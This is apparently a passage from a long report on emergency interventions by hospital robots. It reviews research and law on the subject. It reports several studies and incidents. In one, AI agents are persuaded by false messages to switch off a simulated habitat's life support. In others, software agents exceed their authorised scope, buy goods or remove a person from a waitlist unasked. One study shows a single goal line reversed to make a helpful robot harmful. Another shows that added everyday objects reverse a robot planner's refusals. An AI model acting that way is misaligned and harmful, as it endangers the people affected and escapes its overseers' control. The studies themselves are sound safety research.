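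Muñoz-Avila and colleagues fairly describe the problem as maximising immediate utility. An agent that judged actions only by their results, but looked ahead to the end of the mission, would also refuse to swap John for Sheila. The study is therefore stronger evidence for checking how a detour will affect the original task than for valuing commitments for their own sake.

### What the simulation leaves out

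The corridor robot could apply the "can still succeed" test to each kind of help. If the ward can spare ten minutes, the robot can call the emergency team, wait beside the visitor and still deliver both doses. If it gives one dose away, it can no longer deliver two, however much time it has. A dutiful robot would therefore stop and call the team but would not give away a dose.

But the test always puts the assigned task first. That is reasonable when the task is to save John, because his life is worth as much as Sheila's. It would be a poor rule for a robot delivering clean linen on a tight schedule, which would have to drive past the visitor to avoid being late. The simulation could not reveal this fault because every assigned task in it was a rescue. A hospital would have to say which deliveries can be late and by how much.

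The simulation also removes most of what makes the antidote case hard. Every simulated victim really does need rescuing, and the agent can use their deadlines in its calculations, whereas the visitor may have fainted or been poisoned by something else, and the robot cannot tell how long he has. A simulated rescue uses only time and a place in the vehicle, which is free again once the vehicle reaches the haven, but a dose of antidote can be used only once. The agents also cannot ask anyone, so the user who sent the vehicle to John never hears about Sheila, though a radio message might have brought a second vehicle.

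Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that their rules refer explicitly to victims, hazards and movement, so other settings would need their own. The 1,000 runs give precise averages for this small world, but they don't show how the results would change in a more complete one.

### Judging when to step in

Two other studies from 2026 deal with the step before a rescue, in which a robot recognises that someone needs help. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) present ProAgent, a system that watches a continuous video stream. One model repeatedly chooses whether to stay silent or respond. When it chooses to respond, a second model decides whom to speak to or which available devices to use. ProAgent has a standing role, with permissions and limits, instead of a specific task, and must find tasks itself.

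Yang and colleagues trained the first model on 224,268 sequences from 20,258 videos, labelled with the moments when a response would and would not be useful. They then tested the system on a small robot, Reachy Mini, in 60 physical situations. Twenty called for guidance during an activity, 20 for a warning about an error or risk, and 20 for recognising a person's need and engaging with them. They told each system its responsibilities and what it could do, but not when to step in or how.

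Each cell in the table below gives the average timing error and then the outcome score. The timing error is the number of seconds between when help became appropriate and when the system responded, whether early or late. The outcome score is the share of required events that happened, from 0 to 1, and it falls to 0 if they happened in a forbidden order.

| System | Guidance | Warning | Interaction |
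|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 s, 0.748 | 2.35 s, 0.719 | 9.03 s, 0.618 |

ProAgent had the best scores in every category, but its lead in timing was smallest for warnings, where Gemini 3 was about a third of a second behind. Some of the larger gaps may reflect slow replies rather than poor judgement. In a separate video test, three commercial models averaged between 14 and 20 seconds to produce their first words, partly because of network and service delays, while ProAgent took about one second.

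A second or two matters for a pot that is boiling over, but much less for the visitor, who would wait a minute or more for the emergency team anyway. How often the robot would be wrong about whether to respond at all is more important for him. The 60 cases provide little evidence about that because each called for some response.

The video tests are more informative. When ProAgent had only a general role, such as assisting a driver, it made 0.18 responses a minute that matched none of the reference moments, or about 11 an hour. Some of these may have been useful, since the references did not list every good moment to help. A quiet corridor would probably prompt fewer. When ProAgent had a specific question to answer, the rate fell to 0.04 a minute, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed and unmatched responses, rose from 33 to 42 per cent. A hospital would probably get better results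 by telling its robots to look out for people lying on the floor than to look after everyone.

The model also tended to respond too soon. In a further test of 250 questions, it had to give its first response within two seconds of the right moment. It was on time for 143, early for 71 and late for 10, and it missed 26. An early offer of help may only be annoying, but a robot that gave a drug too early might be treating someone who was about to recover without it.

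In one recording, which resembles the corridor case, a person slumps back on a sofa, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. Yang and colleagues comment that checking on the person may be justified before anyone knows the cause, but that going further needs more evidence and more authority. They also write that "permission to act remains distinct from an inferred need". Their design partly reflects this distinction, because the system can act only through functions that a device has registered, and a device can reject a call for lack of permission. A hospital could register a function for calling the emergency team but not one for opening the drawer.

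The scores do not reflect whether a person objects to being helped, so a robot could earn full marks for approaching someone who wanted to be left alone.

### When people undo the robot's work

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied unprompted help with housework, in which a robot moves objects to where it predicts the user will want them. They included objections in their test. They distinguish robots that know the user's goal and how the user will act, robots that know only the goal, and robots that know neither and must act unprompted.

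Researchers had usually tested such robots by checking their predictions against records of what people did without a robot, so the people could not react to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead simulated three households over several weeks, with two kinds of user. One was a language model that could accept the robot's action, undo it, or redirect the object to where it was needed. If the robot had put a cereal bowl on the counter, for example, this user might make breakfast there. The other followed a script. It skipped anything the robot had already done correctly and fetched misplaced objects from wherever the robot had left them, but it never undid the robot's actions.

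Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 on the recorded data. With the language-model user, their scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002, partly because a wrong action changes the house, leaving the robot in a situation unlike those it learned from, where it makes more mistakes. The researchers also retrained each robot every five days on data that included its own errors.

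Patel and Chernova mainly measured net actions saved, which is the number of actions the robot spared the user minus the number the user took to undo its work, as a percentage of the actions the user would have taken alone. They also counted perturbed actions, in which the user had to move an object from the wrong place. GAP is their method, and the oracle is an ideal robot that knows the user's next moves.

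| Method | Net saved, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, language-model user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% | 10.6% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 19.5% | 62.1% | 25.2% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 51.3% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

STREAK appeared to save a fifth of the scripted user's work. With a user who could undo things, it added about 160 actions for every 100 the user would have performed without it. An evaluation that gives people no way to object can therefore make a system look helpful when it creates extra work.

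GAP did better partly because it learned from the actions that the user undid. It estimates how often the user has accepted each kind of placement, stops repeating one that the user has just rejected, and adjusts how far ahead of time it acts. Patel and Chernova also tried leaving out the rejected actions and training it only on the user's own actions and the robot actions that the user accepted. This made it worse with the scripted user, lowering the net saving by 14.3 percentage points and raising perturbed actions by 19.1 points.

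GAP, the best method, was less reliable when it acted further ahead. With the language-model user, 62 per cent of its actions were right when they served something the user was already doing, compared with 53 per cent when they prepared for something the user had not yet begun.

No real people took part, and Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check whether a language model is a good substitute for them. They also count every action as equally troublesome, apart from the extra trouble of finding a misplaced object. These simplifications are tolerable for cereal bowls, which a household moves every day and can always put back. A robot that learned about rescues in the same way would have very few cases to learn from, and only some of its mistakes could be undone. If it called the emergency team for a man who was only resting, he could send them away and the hospital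 could record a false alarm, but if it gave him the antidote, he could not undo it.

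## Mistaken, pretended and harmful interventions

Even a very good detector would send a hospital's emergency team mostly to people who are not ill, because real collapses in corridors are rare. As an invented example, suppose a robot meets one emergency in every 10,000 trips, and its detector recognises 95 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of other trips.

| What the robot meets | Trips | Alarms |
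|---|---|---|
| A true emergency | 1 | 0.95 |
| No emergency | 9,999 | 50 |

The robot raises about 50 false alarms for each true one. The detector is right on 99.5 per cent of trips, but nearly all of those are trips through an ordinary corridor on which it raises no alarm.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(emergency | alarm) = s·p ÷ [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of trips with an emergency, s is the share of emergencies that the detector recognises, and f is its false alarm rate on other trips. When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on f than on s. Even if the detector recognised every emergency, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise that figure to 16 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the robot could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 trips.

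Moxi's busiest sites make roughly 900 pharmacy deliveries a month. At that rate, 10,000 trips would take about 11 months. The robot would raise a false alarm about once a week and report a real collapse about once a year. After forty false alarms, staff may not hurry to the next call.

A hospital could easily miss this problem in trials. If half the test scenes have an actor lying on the floor, 99.5 per cent of the same detector's alarms will be right. The detector works just as well in a real corridor, but a smaller share of its alarms will be right because people collapse there far less often. That share also varies within the hospital. In a part with one emergency in every 100 trips, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real, so a hospital might reasonably give its robots different rules in different places.

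### Responses that make sense at 2 per cent

When 2 per cent of alarms are real, the good a response does in one real emergency has to outweigh the harm it does in about 50 false alarms.

| Response | Cost of 50 false alarms | Sensible at 2 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and look | Less than an hour of delay, at a minute each | Yes |
| Call someone | Fifty short interruptions for staff | Yes |
| Force a door | Fifty broken doors, and perhaps injuries behind them | No |
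| Inject a drug | Fifty injections into people who do not need it | No |

A robot's call for help causes little disruption only if the hospital chooses carefully whom the robot calls. A full resuscitation team leaves other patients to come, but a nearby nurse, or someone already watching through the robot's camera, can first check whether the team is needed.

Checking again also makes the call more reliable. Suppose the robot speaks to the person on the floor and calls only if nobody answers. If nobody answers in 95 per cent of real emergencies but only 5 per cent of false alarms, just over a quarter of its calls will be for real emergencies. The robot will miss slightly more emergencies, finding about 90 per cent of them instead of 95. The gain also depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If the detector mistakes a coat for a man, the second check will not catch the error,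 because a coat cannot answer.

Stronger evidence can justify a stronger response. Smoke under a door and a voice calling for help behind it should count for much more than an average alarm. But the injection is far from justified. In the earlier calculation, giving the dose at once was only as good as asking first when the robot was right three times in four. To be right that often, this detector could raise only one false alarm in about 32,000 trips.

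Even then, the robot would know only that someone had collapsed. If the poison that the antidote treats caused one collapse in 20, about one in 1,000 of the original detector's alarms would involve someone who needed the antidote.

### Turning a rescuer into an attacker

A robot can also harm people because someone has changed its goal. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, by Vanderelst and Winfield, illustrates this with a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on where it is. The player's robot assistant, Walter, can see through the cups and points to the right one.

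In the laboratory version, one small humanoid robot plays the assistant and another stands in for the human. Two marked places on the floor replace the cups, and only the assistant knows which is correct. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It works out from the human's direction of travel which place she is heading for.
2. It considers five actions: doing nothing, walking to either place, or pointing to either place.
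3. It predicts where the human and the robot would end up after each action.
4. It scores each outcome separately for the human, q_h, and for itself, q_r. Both scores are higher the further that party ends up from the wrong place.
5. It combines these into one score, q, and takes the action with the highest q, provided the best and worst actions differ by enough.

Vanderelst and Winfield built three versions of the assistant by changing a single line, the one that defines q:

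| Version | Rule | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q_h | Waved the human away from the wrong place, and otherwise left her alone |
| Competitive | q = q_r | Went to the correct place itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | q = −q_h | Pointed her to the wrong place if she was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

To help someone, a robot has to predict what she will do and know what would be good or bad for her. It can use the same knowledge to hurt her. The builders of a helpful robot have therefore already done most of the work of building a harmful one. The remaining change may be as small as a minus sign in the code, which a programmer could add by accident.

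The experiment is good evidence that the change is easy to make. It is weaker evidence that the altered robot would succeed against people, because the stand-in always trusted Walter's pointing. A real player who lost twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider one possible defence, which is to make the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disable it if the rules do not match. They doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers. The check might still catch a careless update, but a rescue robot that shuts down whenever it fails to confirm its rules could also be out of action during a network fault.

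Another defence is to verify the robot's choices mathematically, as Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) did in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* for a model of the robot from the hole experiments. The aggressive assistant should fail such a check, but a person who wants a harmful robot can skip it. Verification is most useful when the hospital, or an inspector it trusts, checks the software that is actually running.

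A more general reply is that useful knowledge is nearly always dangerous in this way. A nurse who knows how much of a drug will cure a patient also has a good idea how much would kill him. Hospitals still train nurses, but they control access to the drugs. Vanderelst and Winfield would probably accept this, since they still favour building ethical robots. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, so people need to remain responsible for robots under rules backed by legislation.

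The damage a reversed rule can do also depends on what the robot can do. If someone reversed the rule in a robot that can only stop and call for help, it might ignore people who had collapsed and summon staff to people who were well. That would be serious, but staff would probably notice the pattern. A robot that could open the drawer and give injections could kill someone the first time it acted on the reversed rule.

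### Pretended emergencies

People can manipulate a robot by exploiting its rules, without altering its software. If a robot may make an exception when there is danger, people have a reason to claim danger falsely. For example, if robots give drugs to anyone who has collapsed, someone who wants the drugs might fake a collapse.

Better detection of illness does little to help the robot recognise pretended emergencies, because a good actor shows the same signs as a patient. If real emergencies and convincing pretenders each occur on one trip in 10,000, the robot will meet as many pretended emergencies as real ones, however few false alarms it raises on ordinary trips.

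Pretended emergencies also differ from ordinary mistakes because their number depends on what the robot offers. Before the hospital introduces the rule, nobody gains anything by lying down in front of a delivery robot, so a trial at that stage would include almost no pretenders. They would appear once people learned that the drawer opens.

A claim of urgency can also remove a safeguard. The argument for letting a robot act alone depends partly on having no time to ask, which gives a pretender a reason to make the danger look immediate. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, advises shoppers to slow down and verify any urgent message, because anyone hurrying them hopes they will not think. This is sensible advice about requests for money, but delaying to verify could be fatal for a visitor who has stopped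 breathing and can't prove that he is ill.

The hospital can reduce the conflict by choosing a response that gives a pretender little advantage. If the robot calls a nurse, the pretender still has to deceive the nurse in person, which he could have tried without the robot, so the robot doesn't need to ask for proof before calling. But it should open the drawer only after someone the claimant does not control has confirmed the claim. Even making the robot stop might help someone who wants to delay the ward's delivery, so the hospital also needs another way to get urgent medicines upstairs.

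False claims can also persuade a protector to stop protecting people. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put AI agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat and told them to keep its four crew members alive. The agents later received false messages meant to convince them that protecting the crew was not their job. The habitat's instruments kept giving accurate readings, and the agents could restore life support at any time.

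Agents switched off life support in 90 of the 720 runs that passed quality checks. In 35 runs, the whole crew died while the agent kept it off, and another 12 ended with some of the crew dead after a shutdown. Agents switched life support back on at least once in half of the 90 runs, but in 26 of those they later turned it off again.

The results depended largely on how far the agents were instructed to trust the source of the messages. Newer models generally resisted better, but one still complied in every run when told to trust the source. Habdank also compared the lethal request with a harmless request to skip a redundant check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often, although the comparison is uninformative for models that refused both.

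These figures do not estimate how often such failures would happen in real use, because Habdank selected the messages for their effectiveness. Some agents may also have thought that nobody could die. One of the newer models described its surroundings as a simulation in three-quarters of its runs before any false message arrived. Even so, a hospital should not assume that a robot will keep to a duty to protect life more firmly than to its other instructions. No message that the robot reads on its rounds should be able to change that duty, including one about whether there is an emergency.

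### Software agents that exceed their scope

In 2026, software agents did not always stay within what people had authorised. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from tests and real use, in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, relied mostly on what companies had made public, so the list does not show how common such cases are. After its own agents broke into outside systems during a security evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In September, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite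 meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing tasks but could carry on without asking permission. OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Agents have also spent money without being asked to. In early 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought some. The order cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

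This evidence applies only partly to robots. Some robots may run on the same general-purpose models and could have the same habit of pushing past limits. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts it as overreach when an agent acquires or uses resources it was not meant to use, which would include a robot knowingly giving away the ward's antidote. But in OpenAI's test and in the case of the eggs, the agents went too far while pursuing their tasks, whereas a robot that stops for the visitor puts its task aside. The software evidence is therefore more relevant to a robot that pushes past a patient on crutches to save time than to one that attempts a rescue.

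A robot's body also limits what it can reach. Fowler gave Operator his grocery logins so that it could search, and those logins also gave it access to his saved credit cards. A delivery robot, by contrast, moves at walking pace and needs some means of opening a locked drawer. But a robot has to recognise people and objects through its sensors, so it can make mistakes that a shopping agent cannot.

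Mistakes with medicines are also harder to correct than most mistaken purchases, though software can do lasting harm too. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a man who asked his agent to move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent removed someone ahead of him and then could not put that person back. As with the antidote, the person who lost out had no part in the request.

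More direct evidence comes from tests of the models that plan robots' actions. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave 1,121 unsafe instructions to Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each with a photograph of the place where the robot would carry it out. The model, which also had written safety rules, refused 846 of them. Lin and colleagues then edited the photographs to add one everyday object at a time, without making the task any safer, and asked again.

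At least one added object reversed the refusal in 20.2 per cent of the 846 tasks. On average, a single object reversed it 5.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.24 per cent when the researchers asked again with the original photograph. Objects from a fixed list worked about as well as objects chosen for the task, so ordinary clutter might have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Lin and colleagues tested plans rather than moving robots, and a separate safety system might stop a bad plan before it hurt anyone. Refusals were least reliable when the instruction and the scene each looked harmless but were dangerous in combination. The antidote is this kind of hazard, because it is safe in its drawer and dangerous mainly if it is the wrong drug for the person on the floor. A hospital that wants to keep the drawer shut should therefore use a lock that the planning model cannot open,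 instead of relying on the model to refuse.

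## What the law allows people to do without permission in an emergency

Suppose a doctor finds a poisoned visitor on the floor and forces open a drawer she cannot unlock to get the antidote. Many legal systems would hold that she did not wrong the drawer's owner, even though nobody gave her permission. Judges and legislators made these rules for people, not robots. The rules differ on whose interests a rescuer must serve and who pays afterwards. Medical law separately governs whether she may then treat a visitor who cannot consent.

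### Acting for an absent owner

Agency of necessity is a doctrine of English law that lets someone who is looking after another person's property deal with it in an emergency as if the owner had told them to. It has four main conditions:

1. The owner's property or interests are in real danger.
2. There is no practicable way to get the owner's instructions in time.
3. The person acts in good faith for the owner's benefit.
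4. What they do is reasonable.

If all four conditions hold, the owner pays. In Great Northern Railway v Swaffield (1874), a railway company delivered a horse to a station, found nobody there to collect it, and paid a stable to look after it. The court made the horse's owner repay the company. In Springer v Great Western Railway (1921), a railway company sold a load of tomatoes that was going bad after delays. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him before selling.

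The doctrine would cover some things a delivery robot might do. If the robot's cooling failed, both doses of antidote were going to spoil within the hour, and nobody at the pharmacy answered, the company that runs the robot could send it to a refrigerator on the nearest ward and charge the hospital any reasonable cost. Giving a dose to the visitor is different because it uses up the owner's property to benefit someone else. A carrier's emergency authority covers the goods in its care, not the owner's other aims, so the company could not justify it by arguing that the hospital wants its visitors to live. The company would also fail the second condition if a pharmacist was free to answer the phone.

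Legal systems that draw on Roman law have a broader doctrine called negotiorum gestio, the management of another's affairs. Germany's version is in sections 677 to 687 of its Civil Code, under a name that means roughly "conducting business without a mandate". The helper need not already be looking after anything for the other person. He must act in their interest and in line with their actual or presumed wishes, tell them as soon as he can, and wait for their decision unless waiting would be dangerous.

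A helper who meets these conditions can recover his expenses from the person he helped. If he was trying to avert an imminent danger to that person, he is liable to them only for intentional harm or gross negligence.

This doctrine fits the visitor better, because a rescuer could be managing his affairs while he is unconscious. He presumably wants to live, so the rescuer could later claim the cost of the rescue from him. If the rescue did not match his interests or wishes but he ratifies it when he wakes, the rescuer has the same claim. But he can ratify only what someone did on his behalf. The antidote belonged to the hospital, so whether a rescuer may take it depends on other rules.

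### Using someone else's property

American courts call it private necessity when a person uses or damages someone else's property to avert a greater harm. The leading case on whether this is lawful is the Supreme Court of Vermont's *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908). A man said he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm arose, and that he tied their sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore and destroyed it, injuring the family.

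The judges had to decide only whether he would have a claim if all this were true. They held that he would, because necessity justified using the dock, and wrote that the doctrine "applies with special force to the preservation of human life". The danger had to be real, and the family had to need that dock. The dock owner argued that the family might have moored to natural objects instead, but the judges left that to be settled by the evidence.

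An owner's refusal ends an agent of necessity's authority to act, because that authority takes the place of the owner's instructions. Under the other doctrine, a person may act even if the owner refuses. In *Ploof*, the family could use the dock even though the owner's servant was there and objected.

As the doctor in the corridor starts to force the drawer, an operator watching by camera might drive the robot away to protect the stock. The operator would be acting like the servant who untied the sloop, and the operator's employer might have to pay for the harm to the visitor. The operator would have a better defence than the servant if a patient upstairs needed the same dose, because nobody else was waiting for the dock when the servant untied the sloop.

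Someone who lawfully uses another person's property in an emergency may still have to pay for the damage. In the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at Duluth during a storm that made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and caused $500 of damage. The majority agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The judges compared this to a starving man taking food, who may be free of moral guilt but should pay for the food when he can.

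The majority would have held that the shipowner owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. A similar distinction separates a malfunction from a departure. An operator who releases the dose for the visitor has chosen to sacrifice it. Nobody has made that choice if the robot's latch fails and a dose smashes on the floor, although the maker may face a product liability claim.

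Two of the judges dissented. Justice Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident, since the crew had taken proper care and could not have foreseen such a storm. He also thought that someone who contracts to let ships use a dock accepts the risk of storm damage. A robot company could make a similar argument against a hospital that had hired its robots. The dissent is most persuasive where the parties already have a contract, but those parties can also agree beforehand who pays for a dose used in an emergency.

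### Who bears the loss

A person who destroys property to save lives does not always have to pay for it. The Vermont judges relied on Mouse's Case, an old English decision about a barge with 47 passengers that a storm threatened to sink. One passenger threw another's casket overboard. He did not have to pay for it, because each owner had to bear the loss of property thrown overboard to save lives. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, however, the casket's owner could have claimed against him.

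The Reynolds and the barge differ partly because the casket's weight was part of the danger. The German Civil Code makes a similar distinction. Section 228, translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, allows a person to damage a thing that is causing danger, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. If the robot's battery caught fire beside the visitor, a porter could wreck the robot to put out the fire, and would owe its owner nothing unless the porter had caused the danger.

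Section 904 of the same code covers property that has nothing to do with the danger, such as the antidote. The owner must tolerate interference with it if this is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately great compared with the owner's loss. This test is stricter than section 228's, and the owner can claim compensation. The visitor's life would easily outweigh a broken drawer. Taking the antidote is a harder case because the harm is weighed against the owner's loss, while the person with the most to lose may be a patient who doesn't own it. The hospital could use the compensation to buy another dose, but the new dose might arrive too late for that patient.

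*Vincent* also leaves it unclear who should pay when one person acts and another benefits, because the crew worked for the shipowner who benefited. In the corridor, the operator takes the dose and the visitor benefits. Section 904 does not specify who owes the compensation. The prevailing German view is that the person who interfered with the property owes it and may then be able to recover it from the person they helped. Some scholars think the owner should claim directly from the person who benefited.

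The exception for the overloaded barge may matter most to a hospital. A hospital that runs its robots at night with nobody on call is partly to blame, like the ferryman, and would have a weak claim to make a passing rescuer pay for the dose.

### The pilot's emergency power

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives that pilot final authority over the aircraft's operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations to the extent needed to meet the emergency. A pilot who does so must send the regulator a written report if asked.

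The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* also lets a pilot depart from an air traffic controller's clearance in an emergency, or in response to an advisory from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The pilot must notify the controller as soon as possible. A machine's warning can therefore justify departing from another person's instruction, though the pilot still holds the authority and the machine monitors only one narrow hazard. A hospital could copy this with a rule that if the robot raises an alarm, its operator may override the nurse's order to come straight up.

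The closest match to that operator is the remote pilot of a drone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* gives remote pilots the same power to break the rules in their own part of the Code, with the same duty to report on request. Neither power requires the pilot to be aboard the aircraft.

As drones need less piloting, it becomes harder to say who should hold the emergency power. The United States has proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Each operating company would appoint an operations supervisor and, where needed, flight coordinators, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate (Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*). If a flight has no pilot in command, somebody else needs to hold the emergency power. The final rules were still under federal review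 on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

An organisation can also hold such a power. Course material from Virtual Virginia quotes a rule that lets the holder of an airport's operating certificate deviate from certain requirements to protect life or property. The holder must report any such deviation in writing within 14 days.

These powers excuse breaches of particular aviation rules but do not settle who pays for the damage. A pilot who lands in a field may have broken no aviation rule but still owe the farmer for the crop. A hospital could write a similar power into its own rules, letting the operator on duty send a robot off its route or into a closed ward in an emergency. The operator would then have standing authorisation and would not need to rely on necessity. But the hospital cannot set aside medicines law in this way.

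### When someone has to help

Ships' masters have long had a duty to help strangers in danger, but most people in common-law countries have no such duty. *Jurisprudence of Rescue Under Tort Law* (Kadambi, 2011) gives the example of Union Pacific Railway v. Cappier (1903). A railway car struck a boy, and the company's workers left him to bleed to death. The court found no negligence because the company had no duty to rescue him.

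Vermont is an exception in requiring people who know that someone is in grave physical peril to help, if they can do so without danger to themselves or interference with important duties to others. Kadambi puts the fine for failing to help at $100. Several European countries, including France, Germany, Spain and Finland, make failure to help a crime. Section 323c of Germany's Criminal Code requires help only when it is necessary and can reasonably be expected, in particular without substantial danger to the helper or a breach of other important duties.

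An operator who sees the visitor through the camera could well have such a duty. The operator knows about the danger, runs no risk and can call the emergency team in seconds. The operator would use the robot to carry out the duty, as another person would use a telephone to call an ambulance. The duty would probably not extend beyond making that call, since opening the drawer might breach other duties. If the operator is in another state or country, it may also be unclear which law applies.

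Under a rule like Vermont's, an operator who never looks at the robot's camera feed doesn't know that anyone is in danger, and so has no duty to help. A company could then reduce its staff's legal exposure by having them look less often. The hospital can prevent this by requiring in its contract that operators watch the feed. The hospital may also have its own duties to people on its premises. The Minnesota judges cited an earlier case, Depue v. Flatau, which held householders liable for making a guest leave when he was too ill to travel safely.

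All American states have followed California in adopting Good Samaritan laws, according to a textbook that Kadambi cites. These laws hold licensed health workers to a lower standard of care when they give emergency help outside their regular practice. They might not protect a robot operator, who may have no licence and is paid to watch. They protect rescuers only from claims by the person rescued, so they do not determine who pays for the hospital's antidote.

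### A duty with an empty ship

At sea, the duty to rescue already applies to ships with nobody on board. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Halog examines in *(No) Help in Sight?*, requires states to make their ships' masters help anyone in danger of being lost, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. A master who hears of people in distress must go to them at full speed if this can reasonably be expected. A ship several days away would not normally have to go if others were much closer.

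Some legal writers argue that an unmanned ship has a lesser duty to rescue people, because nobody can reasonably expect a rescue from a ship with no crew, food or cabins. Halog replies that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare, since owners could otherwise escape the duty by building ships useless for rescue. Designers could give an unmanned ship a way to climb aboard and a room with food, water and medical supplies. This would cost more, but in his view commercial considerations cannot outweigh the duty to save lives.

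The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has largely taken this approach. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps the duty with the master and calls for each ship to have a rescue plan. People must be able to use the ship's rescue equipment without a crew, and the ship should be able to shelter them and let them talk to the remote operations centre. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for at least two years, according to IMO (2026). The master remains responsible even when not on board, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. But gCaptain listed the master's legal role and remote operators' responsibilities among the issues the IMO's review had found unresolved.

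The argument for building rescue equipment into robots is weaker in a hospital than at sea, where an uncrewed ship may be the only help for many miles. A hospital corridor robot is usually a minute or two from a nurse, so a reliable way to call one would provide most of the benefit that rescue equipment provides at sea.

A ship's rescue detour can also make someone else's cargo late. Halog traces the protection for such detours to Scaramanga v. Stamp (1880), in which the English judge Cockburn said that the law should not penalise someone for breaking off a contract voyage to help. The ship in that case had stopped for a vessel in distress and could have taken off its crew, but the master agreed to tow the vessel to port for a fee. His ship ran aground and lost its cargo. The shipowner had to pay for the cargo because the detour was justified only to save lives, not to save the other vessel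 for money. By the same reasoning, the robot could stop for the visitor but would not be free to run other errands on the way.

### Whose necessity would it be?

A robot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it needs no defence. If it gives away the antidote, a court would have to decide whether a person or organisation behind it can rely on the emergency as a defence.

The easiest case is one in which an operator makes the decision. An operator who sees the visitor, decides that he needs the dose and releases the drawer has used the hospital's property, with the robot as the tool. Necessity can apply much as it would to someone standing in the corridor, although a camera may show too little to justify the decision.

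The hospital owns the antidote, so it does not need the defence to justify taking it. If it decided months earlier that the robot should give a dose in such a case, it gave standing authorisation when there was no emergency. Its difficulty would be with medicines law and with the patients who might need the stock.

The maker has the weakest claim. If its engineers wrote the rule for opening the drawer without the hospital's agreement, they were in no emergency at the time and could have asked. Even if the danger was real when the robot acted, as it was for the family on Lake Champlain, the engineers had to decide without knowing what a person on the spot might notice, such as that this drawer holds the last doses or that a nurse is running over.

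American law generally also protects a person who reasonably but wrongly believes that an emergency is real. This rule is harder to apply to a robot, because its detection is not a belief in that sense. A court might instead ask whether it was reasonable for the hospital or the maker to rely on the detector. Alarms from the invented detector were right only about 2 per cent of the time, so calling a nurse in response to one would be reasonable, but opening the drawer would be very hard to defend.

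### Which conditions a robot can check

Five conditions recur in these rules, although few rules contain all five. A robot can collect evidence on each condition, but somebody has to decide what the evidence means.

| Condition | What a robot can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
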